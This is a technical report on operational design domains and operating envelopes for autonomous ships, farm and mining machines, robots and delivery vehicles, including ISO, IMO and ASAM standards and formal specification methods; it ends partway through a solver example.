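The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026) reports that IMO's working group on autonomous ships consolidated the operational envelope in its draft code in November 2023. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the whole ship should have one envelope, which includes an ODD for each relevant system or function. This resembles EASA's two levels in aviation, but IMO's ODD can cover any automated or remotely operated system, even one without machine learning.

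The envelope should cover:

- the ship's functions, states and uses
- the area of operation, with its traffic and communications coverage
- environmental limits
- operational limits for each mode during a voyage
- the division of functions and tasks between people and systems
- anything else that significantly affects operation

Each ODD should follow from a risk assessment and include foreseeable malfunctions as well as wind, waves and geographical boundaries. The system should also be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. Leaving an ODD doesn't necessarily take the ship out of its envelope, so IMO distinguishes several stages:

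| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Degraded state | A system has left its ODD, but the ship is still within its envelope |
| Fallback state | The ship can't stay within its envelope and enters a state planned in advance |
| Contingency plan | The ship has gone beyond both its envelope and its planned fallback |

Suppose fog takes a camera system outside its ODD. The ship is in a degraded state if radar and a remote operator can still navigate it safely. If the radar then fails, the ship may have to stop and hold its position as a fallback. The code's chapter on system design calls continued operation at reduced performance a "fallback state", although it would usually count as degraded under the earlier chapter.

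The form attached to a ship's safety certificate has a table for each phase of the voyage, showing who or what performs each function, who supervises it, and where they are. These tables are close to the function mapping that Rødseth and colleagues proposed, and a surveyor can read them without knowing set theory. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode.

IMO has done less for the other aim, an envelope that doesn't name a geographical area, because its code includes the area of operation. But the code's guidance allows some general limits, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles, so a careful owner could still write most of an envelope in terms that apply in other areas.

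The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the code applies to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, so it doesn't cover passenger ferries. The IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). Several delegations called that schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. IMO wants to learn from use of the voluntary code first, but its working group ran out of time to plan how and left that to the committee's December 2026 session.

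### Could an ODD do the same job?

The envelope's state space is the same kind of thing as an ODD, but it is larger than the automation's ODD because it includes states that only a person can handle. For the ship from Orkanger, dense traffic is outside the navigation software's ODD but inside the envelope.

A designer could get the same result with several ODDs, one for each function under each division of work. "Navigation by software" would have one set of conditions and "navigation by an operator ashore" another. ODDs and an allocation of tasks can therefore together express everything in the envelope, but the allocation has to change with the conditions. A fixed list of tasks would be wrong on this ship as soon as traffic built up, although it is enough for a train whose attendant always handles the doors, and rail's "operational conditions" class meets a similar need.

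Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, describes the envelope as an ODD extended with system configurations, changes of state and the allocation of tasks, and the Warwick group plans to align the two concepts. The envelope should also include response times. Under B ZERO's ODD, the system can call an officer 12 minutes before a close encounter, but none of the ODD's 15 factors concerns the officer. If the officer is asleep and needs the 20 minutes that Rødseth and colleagues suggest, the warning comes too late even though the system has followed its ODD.

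The makers could add "officer awake and near the bridge" as an ODD condition, though the road standard wouldn't require it. Remotely driven road vehicles have the same problem, but with much less time available. Under the IMO code, operators should have "ample time" to take control, but the code gives no figure. Surveyors could check this by comparing D with R.

They would have to repeat the check when the staffing changes. IMO gives the example of a control centre that is approved to run one ship and then adds a second. The first ship's route, weather limits and software stay the same, but its operator may now be busy with the second ship when the first needs attention.

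## Robots and working machines off the road

Combine harvesters, mine haulers and robot arms do work besides moving around, and many operate on private land or behind a fence. Machinery safety rules have long required their makers to state the conditions of use, usually without the term ODD. Researchers in farming and mining have since adapted the road taxonomy. Searches of the research literature have found no ODD taxonomy for robots that handle objects.

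### The limits of a machine

A risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, begins with the "limits of the machinery". Standards for particular machines build on it. The edition that ISO (2010) published is still in force and has limits of use, space and time. A draft revision from ISO (2025) keeps these and gives the following details:

- Use limits cover the intended use and any misuse that the makers can reasonably foresee. They include the operating modes, the users' training and physical abilities, and who else may be nearby, including children.
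- Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room people need to operate and maintain it.
- Time limits cover how long the machine and its wearing parts should last, and how often someone should service them.
- Other limits cover the materials the machine processes, how clean it must be, and conditions such as temperature, wet weather and dust.

Under ISO 12100, a company that makes a robot for scrubbing supermarket floors has to consider night staff with little training, a child who climbs on the robot and a worn brush. An ODD based on the road taxonomy would cover the slope of the floor, the lighting and the number of shoppers in the aisle, but it would leave out the staff's training, the child's climbing and the worn brush.

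| Matter | Limits under ISO 12100 | ODD under ISO 34503 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, light and dust | Broad examples, such as indoors or outdoors | Detailed attributes, some with numerical classes |
| People and traffic nearby | Who might come to harm, and how aware they are | Types, density and flow |
| Users' training and abilities | Included | Not in the main taxonomy |
| Foreseeable misuse | Included | Outside the ODD, though testers should cover it |
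| Materials and wear | Included | Not in the main taxonomy |
| Radio links | Not listed separately | Included |

The two also differ in how a machine stays within its limits. The maker of an ordinary floor scrubber can write "dry indoor floors only" in the handbook and rely partly on the operator to follow it. An autonomous scrubber has no operator watching the floor, so it needs a way to detect a puddle. ISO 34503 calls for attributes that the system can check, but the clause on machinery limits does not.

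The revision of ISO 12100 would bring the two a little closer by adding restrictions on artificial intelligence, such as the type of training data, to the use limits. But the first draft failed in a European vote and the second in an ISO vote, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*. The third draft, BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), came out in July. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers will probably have to start with the 2010 edition.

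### Work that changes the field

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for farm machinery. Felske works for a company in the Claas group, which makes harvesters. The proposal uses separate scales for the automation of driving and of farm work, because a tractor may steer itself while a person controls the implement behind it.

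Farm machines typically work at no more than 20 km/h, so they can stop within a short distance. But they can be far wider than cars, and a towed sprayer may span more than 48 metres. The main difficulty is that the work changes the surroundings. A harvester turns standing wheat into stubble, so a description of the field made in the morning is wrong by the afternoon.

Felske and colleagues start from OpenODD, which has nearly the same three top classes as ISO 34503. They rename the scenery class "operational context" and divide it into scenery and process. The process part contains "condition-dependent variables", each with a starting state, a trigger and an end state. For example, a crop is 70 cm high until the cutter bar reaches it, and 20 cm high afterwards. This change affects safety because tall crops can hide a person who would usually be visible in short stubble.

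ISO would normally put a trigger in a test scenario instead of an ODD. Including one in the ODD is reasonable here because the machine causes the change on every pass, and the end state can be the starting state for the next machine. In the wheat example, the harvester leaves stubble of 5 to 25 cm for a cultivator to work on. In a separate example, Felske and colleagues describe a cultivator that accepts stubble only up to 15 cm. If a farmer used this cultivator after the harvester, the harvester could stay within its ODD and still leave a field outside the cultivator's.

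Some limits apply to a machine's work but not to its driving. On a foggy morning, for example, grain may be too moist to harvest even though the combine could still drive safely. Felske and colleagues allow for this by dividing an ODD into smaller ones for functions such as driving and controlling the implement. This is useful because damp grain is a reason to delay harvesting, whereas fog that hides people is a reason to stop the machine.

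### Testing the description against scenarios

In this framework, anything the makers don't mention is outside the ODD, and anything they do mention includes all its subtypes, much as in ISO 34503. "Tractor" therefore means every tractor until the makers narrow it to, say, green tractors under 200 kW. To find out what needs narrowing, Felske and colleagues compare the ODD with scenarios built from seven layers:

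1. the shape and state of the field
2. infrastructure and other fixed surroundings
3. temporary changes, such as a building site beside the field
4. people, animals, vehicles and other objects
5. weather and light
6. digital information, such as a planned route
7. the farming process

The first six come, with slight changes, from PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated cars. The seventh is new and can alter the other six.

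The makers write a first ODD from the use case, the required functions, the system's capabilities and a hazard analysis. They also write scenarios from the same use case. If a scenario crosses a firm limit, they change the scenario or the ODD. If part of the ODD has no scenario, they write scenarios for it or remove it. They repeat this until they can't think of another scenario that would require changing the ODD.

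The cultivator shows how quickly the ODD shrinks. These are the main changes over two rounds:

| Condition | First version | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fields in Europe | Fields in Germany with slopes up to 10% |
| Ground | Any soil, stubble up to 15 cm | The same, but no snow or frozen soil |
| Weather | No rain, snow or hail | Also visibility of at least 50 metres |
| Machine | No particular model | "Tractor X" with "implement Y" |
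| People | The system must detect them | Excludes people 2 metres tall or more |

A scenario in the Austrian foothills led to the slope limit, and one in dense Danish fog led to the visibility limit. The last row came from a scenario with a very tall person half hidden behind crop residue. Felske and colleagues suppose the software might mistake such a person for a tree, so they exclude tall people from the ODD.

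Excluding tall people from the ODD would not protect them. They can still walk into the field, and a machine that misclassifies one as a tree can't detect that it has left its ODD. The slope limit can work because the operator can check a map before work starts. Makers should exclude a condition only if someone can keep it out of the field or the machine can detect it in time.

Felske and colleagues handle people better in the wheat example. The first version of their ODD allowed people in the field only inside machines, but the scenarios included a walker with a dog and spectators with umbrellas. They concluded that nobody could effectively keep people out of the field under normal conditions, so they added people to the ODD.

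The examples are deliberately simplified, and the wheat ODD still has letters in place of its limits for slope, humidity and grain moisture. The stopping rule also depends on what the makers imagine. If nobody thinks of a waterlogged field, for example, no scenario will show that the limit on rain doesn't stop a tractor from sinking into mud the day after it rains. Felske and colleagues review a NATO mobility model that could help. It uses data such as soil type, moisture and slope to estimate the probability that a vehicle can cross a given piece of ground. A maker would still have to choose the probability below which ground falls outside the ODD.

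### Mines

A mine operator has far more control over the surroundings than a city or a farmer does. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), the safety standard for autonomous machines on such sites, provides for an "autonomous operating zone" with controlled access. It also makes the operating environment an input to the risk assessment. Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues (2022) write in *A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining (ODD-UM)* that the standard gives no specific description of this environment. To fill the gap, they added attributes from the standard to PAS 1883, the British road taxonomy.

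| Class | Main additions for underground mines |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Barriers and sensors that control access, traffic control, areas for loading, dumping and meeting, emergency exits |
| Environmental conditions | Electricity supply, ventilation, tunnel lights, links to the supervisor system |
| Dynamic elements | Size of machine and load, special vehicles, lights that show the operating mode |

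Rain is a minor attribute underground because it falls only at the entrance, but water on the roadway still matters. When staff at the mine filled in the list for a tunnel, practical questions came up, such as how many machines fit in a meeting area and how a machine would detect a virtual fence.

A later paper gives numbers for a tunnel that connects underground workings with storage on the surface. The specification in Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punekkat, in *Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments*, is short enough to give almost in full:

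| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Lane | One, 5 km long and 6 m wide, used in both directions |
| Surface and edges | Loose mud or gravel, with rock walls |
| Areas | Moving and meeting |
| Sensors in the tunnel | Laser gates and parking sensors |
| Traffic | Monitored machines, under central control |
| Temperature outside | −40 to +30°C |
| Temperature inside | −5 to +20°C |
| Humidity | 60 to 95% |
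| Particles | Dust, smoke, pollution and airborne water |
| Largest machine | 3 m wide and 11 m long |
| Top speed of autonomous machines | 30 km/h |

The values determine much of the traffic plan. Two machines of the maximum width would fill the tunnel's width, so they can pass only in the meeting areas. A machine at top speed takes ten minutes to drive the length of the tunnel, so without meeting areas another could wait that long at the far end.

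Some risks arise from combinations that the table doesn't show. In winter, a machine may drive from −40°C into much warmer, humid air, where frost or condensation could cover a cold camera lens even though each value is within its range. The makers would need to add a limit on such sudden changes or test for them.

The entry for traffic also needs a qualification. Machines with human drivers may use the tunnel, but Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues treat it as a hazard if one is in the same section as a machine that is driving itself. A simple checklist can't express that rule. They derive it by using the tunnel's ODD as a set of assumptions in STPA, the hazard analysis that maritime researchers have combined with ODDs. They also propose using the ODD to help define the limits of the machinery, which suppliers need for their own risk assessments, so a mine could give a supplier one description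 for both purposes.

In ISO 34503's terms, this table is closer to a TOD than to an ODD, because it describes a particular tunnel and the mine wrote most of it. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025) makes the same distinction for machines such as excavators and bulldozers, and leaves the manufacturer to define the ODD.

The same standard has a separate term for the work, the "dynamic operating task". Digging a trench is such a task, while raising the boom is only a movement within it. A "use case" combines tasks with an ODD. Separating the work from the conditions in this way would also be clearer for trains than the fourth class that Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon proposed. But the standard defines terms and sets no requirements for the machines. A further standard would cover how to establish that the intended functions are safe, including under foreseeable misuse. It was at the committee-draft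 stage in May 2026, according to ISO's *Earth moving machinery* (2026).

### Robots in buildings and public places

The terms for most other robots vary with the kind of machine. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) cites separate safety standards for personal care robots, driverless industrial trucks, robot cells and commercial floor cleaners. A hospital robot that carries linen, mops the corridor and helps patients stand could fall under several of them. If each standard led to its own statement of intended use, the hospital would have to work out which conditions applied to all three jobs.

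Industrial robots already have a division of responsibility similar to the one between ODD and TOD. ISO 10218, whose 2025 editions are cited in *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026), has one part for the robot and another for its application and the cell around it. An arm's manufacturer can state its reach and payload without knowing whether the customer will use it to move cushions or knives, but whoever builds the cell has to consider the hazards of what the arm will handle.

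British regulators are using language closer to that of ODDs. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about inspection robots with six regulatory and assurance bodies. The participants wanted the "operational domain" and its boundaries to be complete and correct, and saw difficulties in reusing robots beyond their original safety limits.

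One workshop case involved a wheeled robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material. The plan assumes that the robot has a detailed map of the inspection points, that its charger is outside the room, and that radiation levels stay stable once it is inside. These assumptions serve as a small, informal ODD. They also show how easily reuse can go wrong, because the same robot could drive into another room where radiation was still rising, and nothing about its wheels or cameras would show the difference.

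*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* proposes modelling the operating domain together with the operating scenarios and the system's capabilities, because widening the domain may mean giving up some tasks. For example, an inspection robot might be safe in much more of a plant if it took photographs but didn't turn valves.

A delivery robot on the pavement could reuse more of the road taxonomy, including the attributes for weather, pedestrians and shared spaces. Its operational design domain would also need to specify kerb heights and, if it delivers to flats, door widths and whether it can use the lift. In *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (2024), which covers land and air, Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang point out that road taxonomies also leave out the needs of robots in industrial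 settings.

Humanoid robots have the least settled terms. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a design framework, uses "safety envelopes" and rules for dividing tasks between people and robots, an approach similar to that in shipping. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that humanoids in factories have no dedicated safety standard yet. It instead puts the robot in a partly enclosed workspace with conventional protection, including a light curtain and an emergency stop.

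An emergency stop that cuts the power makes most industrial machines safer, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. The space limits in a humanoid's ODD therefore have to include the floor it could fall on. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that area extends at least about 1.7 metres in every direction, and further if the robot stumbles first. The ODD would also need to state whether anyone may enter that area while the robot is standing.

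### Handling objects

A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, whereas road vehicles are designed to avoid touching almost everything except the road. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robots that use touch and force, names four conditions such a robot has to perceive and adapt to: the force of the contact, its location, friction, and how far the object deforms. Of these, ISO 34503 covers only friction, and only as the grip of the road surface.

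These conditions also depend on one another, as speed and altitude do for an aircraft. Suppose a gripper with two fingers lifts a drinking glass. Friction at the two fingers has to support the weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least:

F = mg / 2μ

Here m is the mass of the glass, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction. A 0.3 kg glass needs about 3 newtons per finger if μ is 0.5, but about 15 newtons if soap lowers μ to 0.1. If the glass cracks at 12 newtons, the robot can lift it without breaking it when it's dry, but not when it's soapy. An ODD that listed only "glasses up to 0.3 kg" would include soapy glasses that the robot can't lift safely.

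The task matters as much as the object. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on robot manipulation, ranks tasks by the contact they demand. Some require the robot to regulate force during sustained contact, as when wiping a table. Some also require it to let go and take hold again without losing progress, as when unscrewing a lid. A maker could use such a ranking as an ODD attribute, for example to include wiping but not unscrewing.

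Training data can suggest further attributes. *RoboTacDex* (2026), a data set for humanoid hands, covers 22 types of rigid and deformable objects. For most tasks, it shows the robot at two distances from the table, 5 and 15 cm, against a white and a green background. A company that trained a robot only on these recordings would have little reason to expect it to work 40 cm from a table with a patterned cloth. Under EASA's approach in aviation, the company would have to state those ranges, but ISO 34503 has no attributes for them.

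Limits on the robot's own movement are easier to find. In *Contact Harness* (2026), a model that processes images and text controls an arm with these limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance per command | 0.15 m |
| Rotation per command | 90° |
| Speed | 0.035 m/s |
| Speed of rotation | 0.08 radians per second |
| Commands in one batch | 16 |
| Soft limit on force | 10 newtons by default |

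The speed is very low, but the model chooses a full batch of movements before it receives new observations, and a batch of the longest straight movements would take more than a minute. Someone who reached across the table in that time would depend on protection outside the model. The model can also set the soft force limit, so the makers should fix an outer value that it can't exceed, as with the ship's master who adjusts the limits in B ZERO.

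An operational design domain needs separate attributes for people within a machine's reach, because a force that is harmless to the forearm may injure an eye. A draft ISO report, *Safety of machinery* (2025), gives limits of force, pressure and energy for contact between machines and parts of the body up to the shoulders. It leaves out the neck and head, which a robot working at table height could easily hit if the person is sitting or is a child. The draft went back to the committee in February 2026, and ISO has not published it.

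Some robots have to touch people to do their job. A care robot that helps a patient out of bed has to press on her back and arms, perhaps with more force than would be acceptable in an accidental collision. Its makers would have to specify which parts of the body it may touch, how hard, and whether the patient must be awake and able to tell it to stop. A condition like "pedestrians present" covers none of this. ISO 12100 already calls for makers to consider users' strength, age and disabilities, so its use limits are a better starting point for this part of the ODD than anything in the road taxonomy.

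## Writing operating conditions so that a machine can check them

A taxonomy supplies only attributes, such as rainfall. To turn it into a specification, someone has to decide which values the machine can handle, in which combinations, and how to treat conditions that the specification leaves out. For example, a specification might allow operation in no more than 6 mm of rain an hour and limit speed to 3 km/h once the rain exceeds 2.5 mm an hour. A computer can check these limits against readings from a rain gauge and a speedometer.

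### An ODD as a set of points

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, expresses this in the notation of set theory. Each attribute has a set D of possible values. The operational domain (OD) contains every way of choosing one value for each attribute:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

With three road types, and pedestrians either present or absent, the OD has six points. Adding speed makes it infinite, because speed varies continuously.

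A finite list of statements can still pick out the part that a system can handle. Each statement compares one attribute with one value, using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. The maker joins statements with "and" (∧) and reverses them with "not" (¬). Shakeri's example is a system for motorways without pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h:

Spec = (road = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

The ODD is the set of points that make the specification true:

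ODD = {x ∈ OD : Spec(x) = true}

The current operational domain (COD) is a single point, made up of the current values of the operating conditions around the vehicle. To check whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, a computer puts those values into the specification and works out whether the specification is true.

Even this short translation changed the ODD slightly. "Up to 60" normally includes 60, but "< 60" does not, so a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h is inside the ODD according to the sentence but outside it according to the formula. The difference hardly matters for speed, but it would matter for a count of people, because "up to one" allows one person and "fewer than one" allows none.

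An attribute's value also depends on location. Shakeri gives the example of a car driving towards a pedestrian zone, where nobody is at the car's position but someone may be further ahead. "Pedestrian = false" could then be correct at the car's position but wrong further ahead, so the maker has to include the location in the attribute, for example as "people within 5 metres".

### What an "ODD taxonomy" classifies

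Shakeri objects to the term "ODD taxonomy", which both ISO and BSI use. An ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. The attributes in ISO 34503 stay the same whatever sensors a car has, so the standard classifies the OD. Shakeri argues that the mistake has held back research, because there were methods for generating test scenarios from an ODD but none for doing so from the attributes of the OD.

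The objection is logically correct, since the taxonomy supplies the sets D₁ to Dₙ and only a specification selects part of them. The harm to research is less clear, because an ODD with no limits is the same set as the OD, so a method that accepts one should accept the other. But the distinction matters for a framework that covers several sectors, because two makers can adopt the same taxonomy and still have no operating condition in common.

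ISO and European aviation already use the term "OD" differently, and Shakeri adds a third meaning, in which the OD contains every possible combination. Shakeri's definition covers only the physical surroundings, including weather and traffic, yet the example includes the vehicle's own speed as an attribute. Formal notation makes this inconsistency easier to spot but didn't prevent it.

### One parcel route, three machines

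Suppose a company delivers parcels from a depot to a block of flats by van, by drone and by a small robot that drives on the pavement. The specifications for the three vehicles could look like this, with illustrative numbers that don't describe real products.

| Attribute | Van | Drone | Pavement robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (mm per hour) | ≤ 10 | ≤ 6 | ≤ 6 |
| Gusts (m/s) | ≤ 20 | ≤ 12 | ≤ 15 |
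| Light | Day or night | Day | Day, or night with street lamps |
| Surface | Asphalt or concrete road | Paved or grass landing site | Asphalt or paving slabs |
| People | ≤ 30 within 20 m | None within 10 m of the landing point | ≤ 10 within 5 m |
| Own speed (km/h) | ≤ 50 | ≤ 60 | ≤ 6 |
| Parcel (kg) | ≤ 30 | ≤ 2 | ≤ 10 |
| Extra attribute | Clear lane markings | Height ≤ 60 m | Kerbs ≤ 5 cm |
| Conditional limit | If rain > 2.5, speed ≤ 40 | If gusts > 8, parcel ≤ 1 | If rain > 2.5, speed ≤ 3 |

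Each cell is a statement, and a machine is inside its ODD only if every statement in its column is true. In Shakeri's notation, with an arrow for "if … then", the robot's column begins and ends like this:

(rain ≤ 6) ∧ (gusts ≤ 15) ∧ … ∧ (speed ≤ 6) ∧ (rain > 2.5 ⇒ speed ≤ 3)

### Limits that depend on another condition

A conditional statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. When the rain is no heavier than 2.5 mm an hour, the robot's conditional statement is true at any speed, so the general limit of 6 km/h still applies.

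ISO also gives the example of a vehicle that must slow down in rain, where either the vehicle or a dispatcher can apply the lower limit. Without conditional limits, the maker would have to impose the lower speed in all weather or allow the higher speed in rain.

Shakeri leaves conditional statements for later work, but the grammar can already express simple ones. The robot's limit means that heavier rain and higher speed must not occur together:

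¬((rain > 2.5) ∧ (speed > 3))

A more serious restriction is that each statement compares an attribute with a fixed value. An aircraft's stall speed depends on air density, and the force a gripper needs depends on the weight of the glass and the friction at the gripper's fingers. A maker could approximate these relationships with a series of conditional limits, one for each band of values. ASAM, an association that sets standards for the software tools car makers use in development and testing, proposed a more direct method in its concept paper for an ODD language. The language would include arithmetic and functions such as square roots, so the maker could write the formula.

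Checking a limit on duration requires more than the current values. ISO allows a maker to permit heavy rain for up to two minutes, but a single COD doesn't show how long the rain has lasted. The computer must either store earlier readings or treat "minutes of heavy rain so far" as another attribute.

### The three machines at one moment

Suppose it is daylight, with rain falling at 5 mm an hour and gusts of 14 m/s. Each parcel weighs 0.8 kg, the van is travelling at 35 km/h and the robot at 5 km/h. All conditions not listed in this table are within their limits.

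| Statement | Van | Drone | Pavement robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | True (5 ≤ 10) | True (5 ≤ 6) | True (5 ≤ 6) |
| Gusts | True (14 ≤ 20) | False (14 > 12) | True (14 ≤ 15) |
| Conditional limit | True (35 ≤ 40) | True (0.8 ≤ 1) | False (5 > 3) |
| Result | Inside | Outside | Outside |

The drone and the robot are both outside their ODDs. The robot can get back in by slowing to 3 km/h, but the drone can't do anything about the gusts. A check that covered the robot's separate limits but not the conditional one would have passed it, because 5 mm of rain and 5 km/h are each acceptable on their own.

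The weather is the same for all three machines, but each has a different COD. The van's surface is the road and the drone's is the landing site. The people near the robot may be too far from the landing point to be part of the drone's COD.

### Conditions that nobody listed

None of the three specifications sets a limit for hail, so whether the machines may work in it depends on the rule for omissions. Any condition the maker leaves out is outside the ODD in a *restrictive* specification and inside it in a *permissive* one. In ASAM's concept paper, a blank specification therefore permits nothing in restrictive mode and everything in the taxonomy in permissive mode. The terms are easy to confuse because a restrictive specification mostly lists what is permitted.

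Shakeri uses the permissive rule as a basic assumption but gives an example that shows its weakness. A maker may leave smoke out of the specification because the vehicle's sensors work well in it, or because the vehicle cannot detect it. The two specifications look identical, so the permissive rule allows both vehicles to drive in smoke, though only the first maker has reason to expect this to be safe.

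ASAM recommends the restrictive rule for the specification as a whole and a mix of inclusions and exclusions in the individual statements. It quotes a British scenario project's argument that a system is unlikely to have been "specifically designed to function" in a condition nobody foresaw. In ASAM's own example of a permissive mistake, a maker sets no limit on lane width, so the ODD includes lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are narrower than most cars.

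The restrictive rule is the better default for safety, but it makes specifications longer. The van's maker has to write "day or night" even though light doesn't limit the van. Both ISO 34503 and Felske and colleagues reduce this work by including everything under a named attribute. But a maker who names "precipitation" may include hail by accident.

Neither rule helps if the computer has no reading for hail. The COD would then contain no value for hail, and every statement about rain, gusts and speed could still be true in a hailstorm. Under the restrictive rule, the robot should not have been out, which could matter to an investigator afterwards, but the rule doesn't stop the robot at the time.

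### Structured text in ISO 34503

ISO 34503 has requirements for the definition format as well as the taxonomy. They cover:

- which rule applies to omissions
- readability for people
- inclusions, exclusions and conditional limits
- extensions and links between attributes
- objective boundaries
- how to compose statements

The result is structured natural language, meaning ordinary words in a fixed pattern. In roughly this style, the robot's rain limits might read: "Include rainfall up to 6 mm/h. If rainfall exceeds 2.5 mm/h, include speeds up to 3 km/h only."

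A city official can read such a document without training, which helps when deciding whether to let the robot onto the pavement. But people have to find any mistakes. For example, one page might limit rain to 6 mm an hour and another to 8, or a maker might write "light rain" without a figure. Either mistake breaks ISO's rules or the document's own.

BSI has since rewritten PAS 1883, its road taxonomy, as a guide to the ISO standard. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the guide explains the grammar further and adds examples. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* lists detailed examples of how wind and rainfall vary over space and time, which should help with limits such as two minutes of heavy rain.

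### ASAM OpenODD

ASAM distinguishes OpenODD from ISO's format by its main purpose, which is processing by computers, though people should also be able to read it. ASAM released version 1.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Contributors included Volkswagen, Bosch, WMG and the Met Office, Britain's weather service.

The core of the standard is a data model that defines the parts of an ODD and how they connect, independently of any file format. Makers can store the same ODD in YAML (a plain-text format that uses indentation to group data), in tables such as spreadsheets, or in the language that ASAM already uses for test scenarios. Tools can translate between these formats, so an engineer could edit the robot's limits in a spreadsheet and pass them to a simulator in the scenario language.

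The author combines modular rules that include or exclude conditions. The robot's weather rules could be one module and its pavement rules another, and a second robot with the same weather limits could reuse the weather module. The model also covers the OD, the target operational domain (TOD) and the COD. This supports Shakeri's argument, because the same attributes can describe a place or a moment as well as a product.

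OpenODD does not require a particular taxonomy. Volkswagen's Andreas Richter calls the model "taxonomy-agnostic" in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) and describes its use at MOIA America, the group's autonomous-mobility affiliate. Volkswagen has its own taxonomy, which must account for people saying motorway, autobahn or highway. Its management tool validates taxonomies, handles several languages and connects the ODD to scenarios and requirements. Richter also reports that ODDs, at first meant for scenario-based testing, are now also used in approving and operating vehicles, which makes mistakes in them more serious.

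An example in ASAM's concept paper shows how easily such mistakes arise. It was meant to permit speeds up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. In one of the two draft languages, the first rule correctly excludes speeds above 40 km/h in heavy fog, but the second declares low speeds suitable *except* in heavy fog. Read literally, the two rules together keep the vehicle out of heavy fog at any speed. ASAM does not name that draft language among the formats for version 1.0, but the language's own designers wrote the example, so ordinary users will probably make similar errors.

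A standard data model helps software find rules that refer to missing attributes or use the wrong kind of value. The fog example would pass this check because every attribute exists and every value is valid.

### ODDs as configuration files

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing language, Pkl, which Apple developed to manage the many configurations of its phones. A car or robot with adjustable limits presents a similar problem, and Pkl already had working tools.

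An ODD author starts from a template based on ISO 34503, with separate files for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The template defines the attributes and their allowed values, and can set defaults. The author then fills in the template for a particular ODD, and Pkl converts the result to a standard data format if it satisfies all the rules. Skoglund and colleagues also turned the output into a tree diagram for reviewers.

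This catches several kinds of error as the author writes:

- **A value out of range.** The template caps speed limits at 30. When Skoglund and colleagues entered 31, Pkl rejected it and pointed to the line in the template that sets the limit.
- **A value of the wrong kind.** The direction of travel must be either right-hand or left-hand.
- **A missing value.** The direction of travel has no default, so an author who forgets it gets an error.
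- **An attribute that doesn't exist.** Authors can change the template's attributes but not add new ones. If the robot's author typed "gsuts" for "gusts", Pkl would reject the line instead of quietly creating a limit that nothing ever checks.

Pkl can also enforce links between attributes. Skoglund and colleagues give the example that an ODD with trucks needs lanes wider than 2.6 metres.

Defaults save work but weaken the restrictive rule. In the example, the author sets the region, direction of travel, speed limit and lane use. The finished ODD also specifies an ordinary traffic lane with clear markings, apparently from the template's defaults. An author could easily leave both in without thinking about them. Skoglund and colleagues recommend setting safety-critical attributes explicitly, and a stricter template could enforce this by giving them no defaults.

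Another limitation is that the finished ODD in the example records lane width as a single number, 2.8. The template permits widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, but this range only restricts what the author may write. Software in a van can't use that single number to determine whether a lane 3 metres wide is inside the ODD. The author would need to store a minimum and a maximum, which Pkl can do, and other software would have to compare them with the width of the actual lane.

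Skoglund and colleagues set eight criteria and judged that Pkl met five fully and three partly. The gaps are that:

- the files do not refer directly to the taxonomy, so someone has to preserve its meaning in translation
- tracing changes and safety requirements needs outside tools
- checks during operation and links to test scenarios need more work

They chose the criteria and did the scoring themselves, so the list of gaps is more informative than the score. They plan to try the method on a forestry ODD and to check whether it is compatible with OpenODD.

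### Searching for contradictions

Checking one complete COD is easy, because a computer only has to evaluate each statement. Finding out whether an ODD contradicts itself is harder, since nobody can test infinitely many points one at a time. A solver is a program that can help by searching for values that make a set of formulas true, or by proving that none exist.

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates YAML specifications into formulas for the Z3 solver. People previously did this by hand, which was slow and prone to error. The solver first checks whether any situation satisfies the ODD. If none does, the limits contradict one another. The user can also add the values of a COD, and the solver checks whether they are compatible with the ODD.

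Their worked example is a parking assistant:

| Part | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Included | A space longer than 12 m, on a curve |
| Excluded | A puddle or snow on the surface, *and* a location on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane |
| Current situation | 13 m long, on a curve, snow-covered, on the shoulder |

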